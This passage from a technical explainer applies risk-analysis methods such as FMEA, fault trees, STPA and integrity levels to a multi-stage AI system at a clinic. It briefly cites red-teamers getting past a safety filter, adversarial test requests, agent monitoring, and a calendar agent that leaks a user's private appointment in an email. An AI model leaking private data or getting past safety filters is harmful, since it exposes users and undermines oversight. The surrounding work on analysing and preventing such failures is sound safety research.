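Birnbaum importance is the probability of the bad outcome if a part always fails, minus its probability if the part never fails. If every note were wrong, each would have a 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 chance of leading to a wrong order. If no note were wrong, only the drafting stage's mistakes could lead to a wrong order, with a chance of 0.00005 per note. The difference is 0.00995. For the drafting stage, the same calculation gives 0.01 − 0.0002 = 0.0098. Both round to 0.01.

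A part's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the bad outcome's total probability that comes from cases in which that part fails. The note stage accounts for 2 of the 2.5 wrong orders, so its importance is 80%. The drafting stage accounts for the other 20%.

| | Note stage | Drafting stage |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% of notes | 0.5% of drafts |
| Wrong orders a month | 2 | 0.5 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.01 | 0.01 |
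| Fussell-Vesely importance | 80% | 20% |

If the clinic has money to improve one stage, it should choose the note stage, which causes 80% of the wrong orders. A perfect note stage would cut wrong orders from 2.5 a month to 0.5, while a perfect drafting stage would only cut them to 2. But the drafting stage's smaller share doesn't justify a lower risk level, because the share is small only because the stage rarely fails at present. If an update raised its error rate from 0.5% to 5%, it would cause 4.5 more wrong orders a month, as many as the same rise in the medication notes' error rate would cause.

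Birnbaum importance is therefore the better guide to an inherited rating, because it measures the effect of a failure regardless of how often the stage fails today. The value of 0.01 includes credit for the two checks. Setting both miss probabilities to 1 removes that credit and gives about 0.10 for each stage. The Fussell-Vesely shares don't change, because errors from both stages go through the same checks.

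The same arithmetic shows how much the clinic relies on each check. Without the software check, the clinic would place 5 wrong orders a month if clinicians still missed a fifth of the errors. If clinicians signed everything without reading it, the clinic would place 12.5.

Neither measure includes severity. Every note goes to the billing stage, so before any checks are applied, the note stage's Birnbaum importance for a wrong bill is close to 1, about ten times its importance for a wrong order. A rater who compared only those two numbers would conclude that billing errors matter more than order errors. The measures are useful for comparing stages that lead to the same end use, but the severity of errors in that use must be reported alongside them.

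### Versions made for AI

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes AI-FMEA, a version of FMEA for AI with twelve failure modes, including unsupported statements, stale memory and unsafe actions. Each applies at one or more of four levels: a technical component, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents together with its governance. For each failure mode, the paper gives typical causes, signs that it is happening, and controls.

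The entry on information loss applies to the clinic. The causes include repeated summarising and free-form messages between agents, and missing critical facts are one sign. The controls include structured messages, fewer handovers, and passing on pieces of the source along with the summary. For the last of these, the clinic could send the medication stage the sentence in which the doctor stated the dose, so that the clinician can compare it with the draft.

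However, the AI-FMEA has no column for the end effect and no scores. A rater can use it as a checklist of failures, but still has to work out the end effect of each one. It is also only a proposal. Pan and colleagues don't apply it to any of the three cases they discuss, which are about self-driving cars on public roads, attacks on an image classifier, and simulated errors in a car's perception system.

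Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested a method adapted from FMEA, though for a different purpose. They used it to sort a running system's monitor warnings by severity. The system was an early version of a multi-stage agent for financial audits, with known defects in how its parts fitted together. They ran it 220 times on 120 synthetic bundles of documents, some with planted errors. Fixed rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking, so people had to read about 2.3% of the findings.

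That reduction would be impressive if the 243 findings included the errors that mattered, but the experiment can't establish that they did. Defects between the parts kept the monitors from telling runs with planted errors from clean ones, though one monitor did find such a defect in every run. The clinic should therefore confirm that the medication stage receives the whole note, from the right patient, before planting errors to measure how many the software catches, because a faulty connection could distort the result.

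Probabilistic risk assessment is a wider practice that combines scenarios, trees and estimates of harm into risk figures for a whole system. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear regulators and operators use it to estimate how likely a sequence of faults is to damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors work forward from what a system can do, with tools such as event trees, and backward from possible harms, with tools such as fault trees. They estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it and combine the results.

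Because good data is rare, the assessors choose from broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. There are nine levels of likelihood, mostly a factor of ten or more apart, and six levels of harm. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors must record their evidence and assumptions for every estimate. For example, if red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor would treat that figure as partial evidence for that step and consider how closely the test resembled real conditions.

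The main addition for tracing errors is a set of 26 "propagation operators", which describe how a risk spreads or grows between one step and the next. Several apply to the clinic:

- Accumulation: small harms add up to a large one, as when hundreds of slightly wrong notes gradually distort a patient's history.
- Correlation: many copies of a system make related mistakes. If two hundred clinics use the same note stage, they may all confuse the same two drugs.
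- Compounding: a harm appears only when something else also goes wrong, such as a wrong dose on a day when the software check is down.
- Entrainment: people come to depend on the system. Clinicians who have seen months of good drafts may read them less carefully, so the miss rate of 0.2 goes up.

Standard trees can represent most of these effects, but a team has to think of the effects first. The operators help with that but don't supply numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues expect most estimates of how risks spread through society to come from structured expert judgment.

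Their scales also suit harms much larger than a clinic's. The lowest of the six harm levels extends to roughly 20 deaths, so a wrong charge and a fatal overdose could both fall at or below it. A clinic that signs 2.5 wrong orders a month is also almost certain to sign at least one in a year, which is the top of the likelihood scale. The clinic would do better to keep its own levels and borrow the operators and the written assumptions.

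Experts in risk assessment reviewed the framework during development, and their comments led to changes. In 2025 the workbook that implements it was an alpha version in its first user tests. Wisakanto and colleagues report no study of whether the framework's estimates are accurate or whether separate teams reach similar ones. They warn that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and that estimates for rare events are hard to validate.

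### What the methods need and AI systems seldom supply

All of these methods work best with a fixed list of uses. An FMEA needs an end use to complete the end-effect column, a HAZOP team needs an arrow on the diagram to examine, and a fault tree starts from a named outcome. The clinic's total of 2.5 wrong orders leaves out any harm done through the referral letters, because the calculation in effect assigns a probability of zero to any path missing from the diagram.

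Gutfraind and Bier argue against using probabilistic risk assessment for most systems built on language models, because the calculation adds up frequency times consequence over every possible bad event, and nobody can list all the events for such an open-ended system or say how often each one occurs. They recommend drawing on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that don't need probabilities, including HAZOP, layers of defence and designs that fail safely. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that an assessment can't cover unknown risks completely, but argue that broad estimates with written reasons are a better basis for decisions than simply stating that something is plausible.

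For an intermediate output, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The clinic processes 10,000 notes a month, so it can measure how often notes are wrong and how many planted errors the checks miss, and it makes sense to use numbers for that path. It can't measure how often somebody will find a new use for the archive, so there it needs methods like HAZOP and a list that people keep up to date. The 2.5 should be labeled with the uses it covers.

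Fault trees and occurrence scores also need failure rates that stay stable long enough to measure. Pumps of a given type wear out in much the same way from year to year, but a vendor can replace the model behind the note stage overnight. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists version drift among fifteen hidden failure modes and names performance losses from updates as a problem in production. Suppose an update raises the share of faulty notes from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic would need to check about 3,800 notes from each version. If its staff can check 1,000 notes a month, checking both sets would take almost eight months, and the vendor may have updated the model again by then.

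Good records don't always solve the problem. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report each time a car leaves autonomous mode, and the available data include the miles driven, so anyone can calculate a rate. Pan and colleagues analysed two years of these reports. Waymo's 224 events seemed to show a weak decline, but the counts varied more from month to month than a simple random model allows. After correcting for that, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. They add that AI agents have no comparable field record linking failures to the amount of use, and that without one, collections of incident reports can't provide failure rates.

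Perrier suggests starting without such data by borrowing a distribution from a similar process that has records, adding a small probability of extreme failure, and refitting the model as results come in. The clinic could start from the error rate in notes that doctors typed themselves. But experts have to choose the probability and size of the extreme failures by judgment, and those figures matter most for a stage that feeds drug orders.

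Finally, the methods assume that the team can say which part failed. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that, unlike a power grid, modern AI doesn't break down into smaller mechanical parts with known failure rates. This is less of a problem for the clinic, because it can test the note stage and the drafting stage separately without understanding what goes on inside either. Errors that arise from the two stages together are harder to deal with. Pan and colleagues describe a study that injected errors into the simulated perception system of a self-driving car. A model in which an error in one module could trigger errors in another fitted the results better than models that treated each module's errors as independent.

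Some failures happen without any part being faulty. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each appears to have worked normally on its own. The clinic could have the same problem with a note that reads "restart her usual dose". The note may accurately record what the doctor said, and the drafting stage may reasonably fill in the dose from the last order in the file. If another doctor has since changed the dose, the draft is wrong, but the cause has no obvious place in the fault tree. The clinic could assign it to either the note stage or the drafting stage, and the 80% and 20% would change depending on which it chose. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed for failures like these, in which the harm comes from how the parts interact.

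## Finding harm from interactions between stages with STPA

Suppose the note that reads "restart her usual dose" correctly records what a doctor told a patient on Monday about her blood thinner. The medication stage fills in the dose from her last order, and the draft waits for a signature. On Tuesday a colleague sees the patient's blood test, phones her and halves the dose. The clinic doesn't record phone calls, so the AI system writes no note of the change. On Wednesday the first doctor compares the draft with Monday's note, sees that they match, and signs. If the software check also compares drafts with notes, it finds nothing wrong either, and the patient takes twice the dose she should.

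STPA, which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, is a way of finding in advance how a system can fail even when every stage works as designed. Analysts treat accidents as failures of control, in which a person or machine takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances, often because of wrong information about them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The sensors on the spacecraft's legs normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but this was left out of the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

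Slides published by INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, use the same accident to distinguish safety from reliability. Monday's note was reliable, yet ordering from it on Wednesday was unsafe, whereas an archive entry with the wrong reason for a visit is unreliable but poses little danger.

### Working through the medication orders

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. A loss can be any harm that matters to the people affected, such as an injury or a wrong bill. For each loss, the team then describes the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to the loss in the worst circumstances.

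| Loss | Severity | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies or suffers lasting injury | 4 | A patient is taking a drug or dose that is wrong for her present condition |
| Somebody pays a wrong charge | 2 | A bill lists a procedure that never took place |
| Staff lose time | 1 | Staff can't find a past visit |

"The note contains an error" is deliberately not listed as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard because it makes other causes easy to overlook. A team that started from this hazard would check notes for errors, and Monday's note would pass that check.

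The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback. In the clinic, the doctor is a controller who directs the patient's treatment by starting, changing or stopping orders. The feedback includes the note, test results and whatever the patient says. The doctor uses this feedback to form a picture of the patient's situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model, and bases decisions on it.

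To draw this diagram, the team starts from a decision and adds everything the decision relies on, including information that should arrive but doesn't. The earlier graph of uses instead followed the note's text forward to its readers. Drawing the new diagram may be enough to expose the problem, which is that two doctors can change the same drug and no arrow runs from one to the other.

(It isn't obvious whether a draft order is feedback to the doctor or a command that the doctor passes on. According to Leveson and Thomas, such mix-ups seldom matter much. A team that fails to consider a late command in one step will usually come across it as late feedback in the next.)

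In the third step, the team checks each control action for four types of circumstances that would make it unsafe.

| Type | Example for ordering a drug |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The doctor orders nothing for a patient who needs an antibiotic |
| Taken when harmful | The doctor orders the old dose after a colleague has halved it |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doctor orders a dose before the blood test that should determine it |
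| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The doctor leaves a repeat prescription running after the patient should have stopped |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, but this applies only to the categories, and a team can still fail to think of circumstances that belong in them. They also want each entry to describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "The doctor wrongly thinks the dose is unchanged" is a cause, so it belongs in the last step of the analysis.

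The fourth step is to write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. If the doctor's picture of the patient is wrong, there are four possible reasons:

- The information is wrong, as when the note gives the wrong dose.
- The information is right, but the doctor misreads or ignores it.
- The right information arrives too late.
- Nobody produces the information at all, as with the phone call.

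The clinic's monthly test of the note stage covers only wrong information. Harm could also occur if the doctor understands the case correctly but follows a bad rule, or signs the right order but it gets lost on the way to the pharmacy. Newcomers may get stuck when building such scenarios, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for them, which is also meant to help reviewers find gaps.

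The team can then turn the scenarios into requirements. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems trained by reinforcement learning, counts this as a fifth step. For the clinic, one requirement would be that a doctor can't sign a draft if anyone has changed the patient's drugs since the system wrote it. This requirement applies to the signing screen, so the note stage doesn't need to change.

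### What a rater gains and what is missing

STPA suits intermediate outputs because it starts from losses, so a stage matters to the extent that some decision relies on its output. Every scenario traces back through an unsafe action and a hazard to at least one loss. The rater can collect the scenarios that involve a stage and rate the stage by the most severe loss among them. The note stage keeps its rating of 4. The queue where drafts wait for a signature should also get a 4, because an order can go out of date there and injure a patient. This second result is more useful, since nobody had thought of rating a queue that only stores text.

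STPA's handling of safeguards is also consistent with the inherited rating. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists to stop it, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case.

A HAZOP team could also have found the outdated draft by applying the guide word "late" to the arrow from the medication stage to the doctor. It would have been less likely to think of the phone call, which isn't on any arrow.

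STPA doesn't give the team a probability. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and object to treating software and people as parts that fail at random with a known frequency. They suggest ranking the results by the losses they lead to, but that leaves many ties. A clinic might well find thirty scenarios that end in lasting injury and have no way of telling which to fix first. It needs a further rule, and a 2023 report by VTT, a Finnish research institute, lists prioritising as an extension of the basic method.

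One possible rule is to count whatever the clinic can. Its records show when the system wrote each draft, when the doctor signed it and when anyone changed the patient's drugs. Without the scenario, the clinic would not have known to search these records for outdated drafts that doctors signed. Suppose it finds 4 in a typical month. Adding them to the 2.5 wrong orders a month from the fault tree in the previous section would bring the total to 6.5, and the note stage's share would fall from 80% to 31%. Fixing the signing screen would then prevent more wrong orders than a perfect note stage would.

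### Comparisons with FMEA

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and HAZOP, analysts using STPA found every cause that the older methods revealed and many more, at much lower cost. These are strong claims from two people who develop and teach the method, and the handbook cites workshop presentations as support.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) describe one comparison in more detail in *Beyond the ML Model*. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate text-to-image systems. They then applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product, looking separately at three parts of its life.

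| Part | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The identical totals are a coincidence and don't mean much, since Rismani and colleagues describe most of the lists as incomplete. FMEA was especially thorough on the steps of a process. It found, for example, that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words only some social groups use. STPA found some of the same problems, and also problems between teams. The people who set the requirements for filtering might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. The product team might also tune the image model without seeing what the output filter blocked. That last problem is missing feedback, like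 the phone call in the clinic.

The same researchers did both analyses from the same material, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they call the work a proof of concept. It suggests that the two lists differ enough that both are worth having, but it doesn't support the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does and more.

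Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who know one process well should do its FMEA, and someone with a view of the whole system should do the STPA. The STPA should preferably come earlier, because it's harder to change how parts interact than to change a part. In the clinic, the vendor could do an FMEA of the note stage, but only the clinic can do the STPA, because the vendor doesn't know who phones patients.

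Plain STPA may also miss problems inside a trained model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes an extended version, DeepSTPA, that covers the development process and the model's finer-grained functions. In a comparison by its developers, DeepSTPA identified more hazards than plain STPA but was more complicated and took longer.

### From hazards to enforceable rules

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) start with STPA and then develop rules that a program could enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease from 12 to 1, which conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues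 in an email that reveals the appointment.

There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended. The appointment's title, an intermediate output, is harmless while it stays in the user's own calendar, but it does harm once the agent uses it to explain a change to someone else.

To anticipate this, Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others at the meeting value prompt notice, so a late notification is also a loss. The researchers then work out what behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user has authorised it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell the other attendees.

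A program can't verify a phrase like "essential details", so they make both requirements more exact. Under the first, all details of an event are private from anyone who isn't attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email must leave out whatever is private from its recipient. Under the second, the agent's next step after each change to an event must be to send one email to every attendee, which also keeps it from protecting the user's privacy by never emailing anyone.

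Doshi and colleagues enforce such rules in four tiers. The clinic could use the same tiers for its drafts.

| Tier | What it does | Calendar agent | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbids a step | Putting private data in an email | Signing a draft after someone has changed the patient's drugs |
| Mustlist | Requires a step | One email to each attendee after a change | A new draft whenever someone changes the patient's drugs |
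| Allowlist | Permits a step without asking | The first notification to each attendee | Storing a finished note in the archive |
| Confirmation | Asks a person first | Including private information in an email | Ordering a dose that differs from the last one |

Under this proposal, a separate program checks every tool call before it runs, so that the agent can't get around the rules. A second language model screening outgoing emails would make leaks rarer, but it could miss that a title was sensitive. Asking the user to confirm everything also works poorly, because people get used to the requests and stop paying attention. With the four tiers, the user has to decide only the doubtful or serious cases.

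To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modeled the agent in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. The model includes the agent's tools, messages and possible steps, with information-flow labels on the data. The Alloy Analyzer then checks every sequence of steps up to a set length to find any that break a rule. When the rules were not enforced, it soon found sequences in which private data ended up in an outside email. It found none when they were enforced, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

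This is a much stronger result than a test on a few hundred examples, but it applies only to the model, covers only sequences within the length limit, and assumes that the labels are right. If the calendar labelled the appointment "public", the email would break no rule. The clinic's blocklist has a similar gap. If the colleague halves the dose by phone and forgets to enter it in the record, the signing screen cannot detect the change.

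The work is a vision paper that presents a formal model but has not been tested in deployment. Doshi and colleagues plan to build the program that would intercept tool calls and to run an evaluation with real tools and workflows, but they have not yet done either. They consider only agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. They also accept that agents may be unsuitable for some high-stakes work.

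### Testing how agents work together

The Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation, has published techniques that can supply some of the measurements STPA lacks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. They describe six ways in which such systems fail:

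- One agent's error spreads to the others.
- Messages between agents lose information or change meaning.
- Agents built on similar models share the same blind spots.
- Agents go along with each other's mistakes.
- Agents misjudge what other agents know or will do.
- Agents pursue targets that conflict.

In their invented example of a change in meaning, one agent manages a power grid during a blackout and another writes announcements to the public. The grid agent reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. The other agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and announces that people can use power normally. Thousands do, and the substation goes down again, even though the grid agent's report was correct. A doctor's note could cause the same problem if it describes a patient's chest pain as "stable", meaning no worse than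 last month, and the medication stage treats the complaint as settled and drafts nothing.

The techniques include simulations, analysis of operating data, comparison with a baseline such as the existing process, and red teaming. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in phases, keeping the potential for damage low at first and raising it only once earlier results are good. The clinic could first run the medication stage without showing anyone its drafts, and compare them with the orders doctors write themselves. It could then show doctors the drafts for low-risk drugs, and the rest later.

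They put most weight on validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to and supports the conclusions people draw from it. If the clinic simulates 500 visits, each with one patient and one doctor, the medication stage could pass all of them and the clinic would still not know what happens when two doctors change the same drug. STPA scenarios are a good source of cases for such a test.

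Reid and colleagues leave out severity because it depends too much on the particular organisation and use. Their techniques can help a clinic estimate how often a scenario occurs, but the clinic still has to get the severity score of 4 from its own list of losses.

### Using a language model to do the analysis

The lead researcher on the image product spent 10 to 12 hours on each STPA analysis, and each covered only part of the product. Because STPA takes time, several groups have built tools in which a language model drafts the losses, unsafe actions and scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool and reports high accuracy on engineers' and researchers' analyses of real systems.

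Such a tool is itself a multi-stage AI system whose intermediate outputs feed safety decisions. For this reason, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* The hazards they found include a report emailed with known errors still in it, and two results that look comparable but come from different model versions. They derived 29 rules for the tool from these hazards.

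The rules were tested on 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a safety standard. The 21 rules about the content of the analysis raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. Adding the other eight rules, which cover things like logging and version control, made no measurable difference, though single requests like these barely test them.

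The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, so the model can't skip one without giving a reason. Even so, on the same three systems (emergency braking for cars, an infusion pump and automatic landing for drones), Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. Both models are old now, and the gap may be smaller with current ones. But a short list from such a tool doesn't show that a system is safe, and a long one may contain a lot of padding.

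Tetteh and colleagues also report that an early result didn't hold up when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings. In the early run, the tool seemed to cover all eight logging and version-control topics only when it had the full set of rules. In the repeat, it covered six with no rules and three with the full set. They measured coverage by searching the text for keywords, which can't establish whether an analysis is good.

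A tool like this could save the clinic hours of filling in tables. But it works from a description that someone has to write, and few people would think to mention that the clinic doesn't record phone calls, which is how the dose can end up outdated. The team would still need to ask the doctors how a patient's dose can change without a visit.

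## Carrying the rating back from the end use to the step

With STPA, the clinic rated the note stage by the worst loss in any scenario that involved it, which was a 4. This method reduces several end uses to a single level but ignores how many notes reach each use. The clinic could instead add up the harm over all the uses. Both methods currently put the note stage near the top, but they would give different ratings if very few notes fed medication orders.

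### The maximum rule

Under the maximum rule, a stage gets the level of the worst end use its output can reach. The rater starts at the end uses and works back through the graph, giving each stage the highest level among the stages and end uses it feeds directly. If another stage turns the recording into a transcript for the note stage, the transcript stage also gets a 4, even though two other stages come between it and an order.

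US federal agencies have long combined ratings this way in information security. The rule comes from *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), a 2004 standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An agency rates each type of information as low, moderate or high three times, for the harm that a leak, an improper change and a loss of access would each cause. For each of the three, a system takes the highest rating among all the information it holds, which NIST calls the "high water mark". One of the standard's examples is the control system of a power plant that supplies a military base.

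| | Leak | Improper change | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Low | High | High |

The managers in the example then raise the system's rating for leaks to Moderate, because a breach could also disclose how the system works. So the high water mark is a minimum that managers can exceed.

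NIST keeps the columns separate, and a clinic should too. The clinic's severity levels cover only errors. An archive search that misses a visit is rated 1, but a leak of the whole archive could be far worse. With a single rating for both, the clinic couldn't tell which one it has to guard against.

FIPS 199 also requires password files and network routing tables to be protected at the same level as the most sensitive user information on the system. These files matter only because of what they give access to, and a password file, like an intermediate output, does no harm until somebody uses it.

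FIPS 199 supports the method of combining levels, but the clinic has to define the levels itself. NIST is concerned with breaches, so "improper change" means an unauthorised one and wouldn't include a language model's ordinary error. NIST also recognises that running programs need protection, but for simplicity it assumes that the ratings of the information already cover the worst case. Someone rating AI stages is rating those programs.

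### The expected-harm rule

The expected-harm rule adds up, over all the uses, the number of errors that reach a use multiplied by a weight for the harm they do there. For the note stage the score is

Σ N × r × e × w

where N, r and e are, as before, the number of notes, the share that goes to a use and the error rate among those notes. The weight w is the average harm from one faulty note if no later check catches it, measured against one faulty note in the archive. Suppose the clinic chooses weights of 1, 10 and 1,000.

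| Use | Faulty notes a month | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search archive | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Billing codes | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Draft medication orders | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | | | 22,200 |

The medication drafts make up 90% of the score, although they receive the fewest faulty notes.

Now suppose that only 0.1% of the notes feed medication orders. That is 10 notes a month, of which 0.2 are faulty on average, so the expected-harm score is 200 + 2,000 + 200 = 2,400. In January, before anyone connected the medication drafts, it was 2,200. Adding a use that can kill a patient therefore raises the score by only 9%, while the maximum rule still gives level 4.

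The clinic also has to choose cut-offs to convert the score into a level. For example, a score above 20,000 could be a 4, and a score from 1,000 to 5,000 could be a 2. With these cut-offs, the note stage would drop from 4 to 2 purely because fewer notes feed the orders.

The severity levels don't determine the weights either, because they are only ranks. Someone has to decide how many wrong charges are as bad as one unchecked error in a drug order, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten. If the medication weight is 100 instead of 1,000, the original total falls from 22,200 to 4,200, and billing contributes as much to it as medication does.

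### Choosing between the rules

The maximum rule is easier to apply early and harder to argue with. It needs only a list of uses and a severity for each, so the clinic could have re-rated the note stage on the day in June when somebody connected the drafts, before anyone had counted anything. It also copes with the referral letters, for which the clinic has no numbers. If a faulty letter could lead a hospital to give the wrong treatment, the maximum rule counts it at once, whereas the sum leaves it at zero until somebody estimates how often staff copy from the archive. (Uses that nobody can identify need a rule of their own, which comes later.)

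This method soon stops distinguishing between stages. In a well-connected system, nearly every stage can feed into a use with grave consequences, so nearly every stage gets a 4 and reviewers go back to spreading their time evenly. Federal agencies have the same difficulty, and *RA-2 Security Categorization* describes an optional remedy. This enhancement, called *impact-level prioritization*, lets an agency rank systems within a level, so that a moderate system might be at the low or the high end of moderate.

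The expected-harm rule is better for deciding where to spend money. If 0.1% of notes feed orders, and one faulty note in twenty harms a patient as assumed earlier, the clinic would harm about one patient every eight years this way, so it might do more good by fixing its bills. But the answer may be different for a vendor whose note stage runs in 200 such clinics, where the same faults would harm about 24 patients a year. Averages also hide rare disasters, as Perrier's delivery simulation showed.

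A sensible compromise is to set each stage's level with the maximum rule and use the score to rank stages that share a level. The note stage and the drafting stage are both at level 4. The drafting stage introduces 5 errors a month of its own, which gives it a score of 5 × 1,000 = 5,000. The note stage scores 22,200, so the clinic should improve it first.

The clinic shouldn't use the score to decide how strictly to control changes to a stage, though, because the score, like the Fussell-Vesely shares, falls whenever the stage is doing well.

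### Integrity levels in cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, takes a position between the two rules. Its hazard assessment is in part 3, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which ISO has marked for revision. A carmaker gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management, abbreviated QM. According to slides from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, three factors determine the level:

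- Severity is how badly people could be hurt, from 1 to 3.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from 1 to 4.
- Controllability is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm, from 1 to 3.

The standard has a table for combining the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, which happens to match a simple sum. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. If the steering locks at speed, the total could well be 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. If a failure is just as deadly and just as hard to control, but is dangerous only in a situation that drivers almost never meet, the total is 7 and the hazard is ASIL A.

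Frequency therefore affects the rating, but in coarse steps. The standard's guidance puts situations that take up 1–10% of driving time at exposure 3 and those below 1% at exposure 2. By analogy, if a clinic cut the share of its notes sent to the medication stage from 10% to 0.1%, the rating would drop by one letter, whereas the expected-harm score for that use would fall by 99%.

How often the part fails doesn't affect its rating. The Volpe Center lists this as a strength of ISO 26262 and contrasts it with IEC 61508, a general industrial standard that uses component failure rates. The clinic's inherited rating likewise doesn't depend on how well the note stage did in its last test.

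The carmaker then writes a safety goal for the hazard, assigns it the hazard's level, and derives technical requirements from the goal. Each requirement keeps the goal's level. A part that has to meet several requirements takes the highest of their levels, again following the maximum rule.

An exception applies to parts that can't disturb each other, a condition the standard calls freedom from interference. LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, explains this as the absence of failures that spread from one element to another and break a safety requirement. In the clinic, the archive's search page could keep its rating of 1 while running on the same server as the medication stage if a crash of the search page can't delay or change an order. The exception doesn't apply to the note stage, because its errors reach the orders through the text itself.

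A new feature can also make a system depend more on its older parts. Becker, describing Volpe research for the US road safety agency, points out that the safety of driver assistance and automated driving relies in part on the underlying vehicle systems. A carmaker that adds such a feature may have to review the ratings it gave those systems years ago, as the clinic should have done in June.

### Splitting a level between independent parts

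A carmaker can split an ASIL D requirement between two parts if either part alone would be enough to prevent the hazard. It can build both parts to ASIL B, build one to C and the other to A, or build one to D and treat the other as QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels in any permitted split add up to the old one.

The conditions are strict:

- Each part must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself.
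- The parts must be independent, and the carmaker has to analyse whether a single cause could disable both or whether a failure in one could spread to the other.
- The carmaker must still integrate and test the combination to the original level.

Two copies of the same software usually don't qualify, because they contain the same mistakes. Each part's label also records the level it was derived from. A part built to ASIL B as one of two that together meet ASIL D is labelled B(D), so anyone who removes the other part can see that B is no longer enough.

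Suppose the clinic wants to split its medication requirement between the note stage and the software check on the drafts. If the check compares each draft with the note, the split fails the first condition, because the check would pass a draft that faithfully repeats a wrong note. The check would have to work from the recording. Even then, if it uses the same speech recognition as the note stage, both might mishear the same drug name. (How independent such checks are in practice is a matter for the next section.)

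The clinic could not write "4 = 2 + 2" either. The arithmetic of the ASIL letters is a convention that comes with detailed requirements for how engineers build and test a part at each level. The clinic's levels describe only how bad a harm would be, so adding them cannot show how well two weak stages protect a patient.

### Assurance levels in aircraft

Aircraft makers use five software levels, from A to E, under the DO-178C standard. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes level A as software whose failure could be catastrophic and level E as software whose failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much work the developer has to do, with 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E.

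According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the assurance level of an aircraft function depends first on the severity of a failure, but an architecture that limits the harm can lower it. For example, if a catastrophic failure happens only when two independent parts fail, the developer may be able to build both to level B instead of level A.

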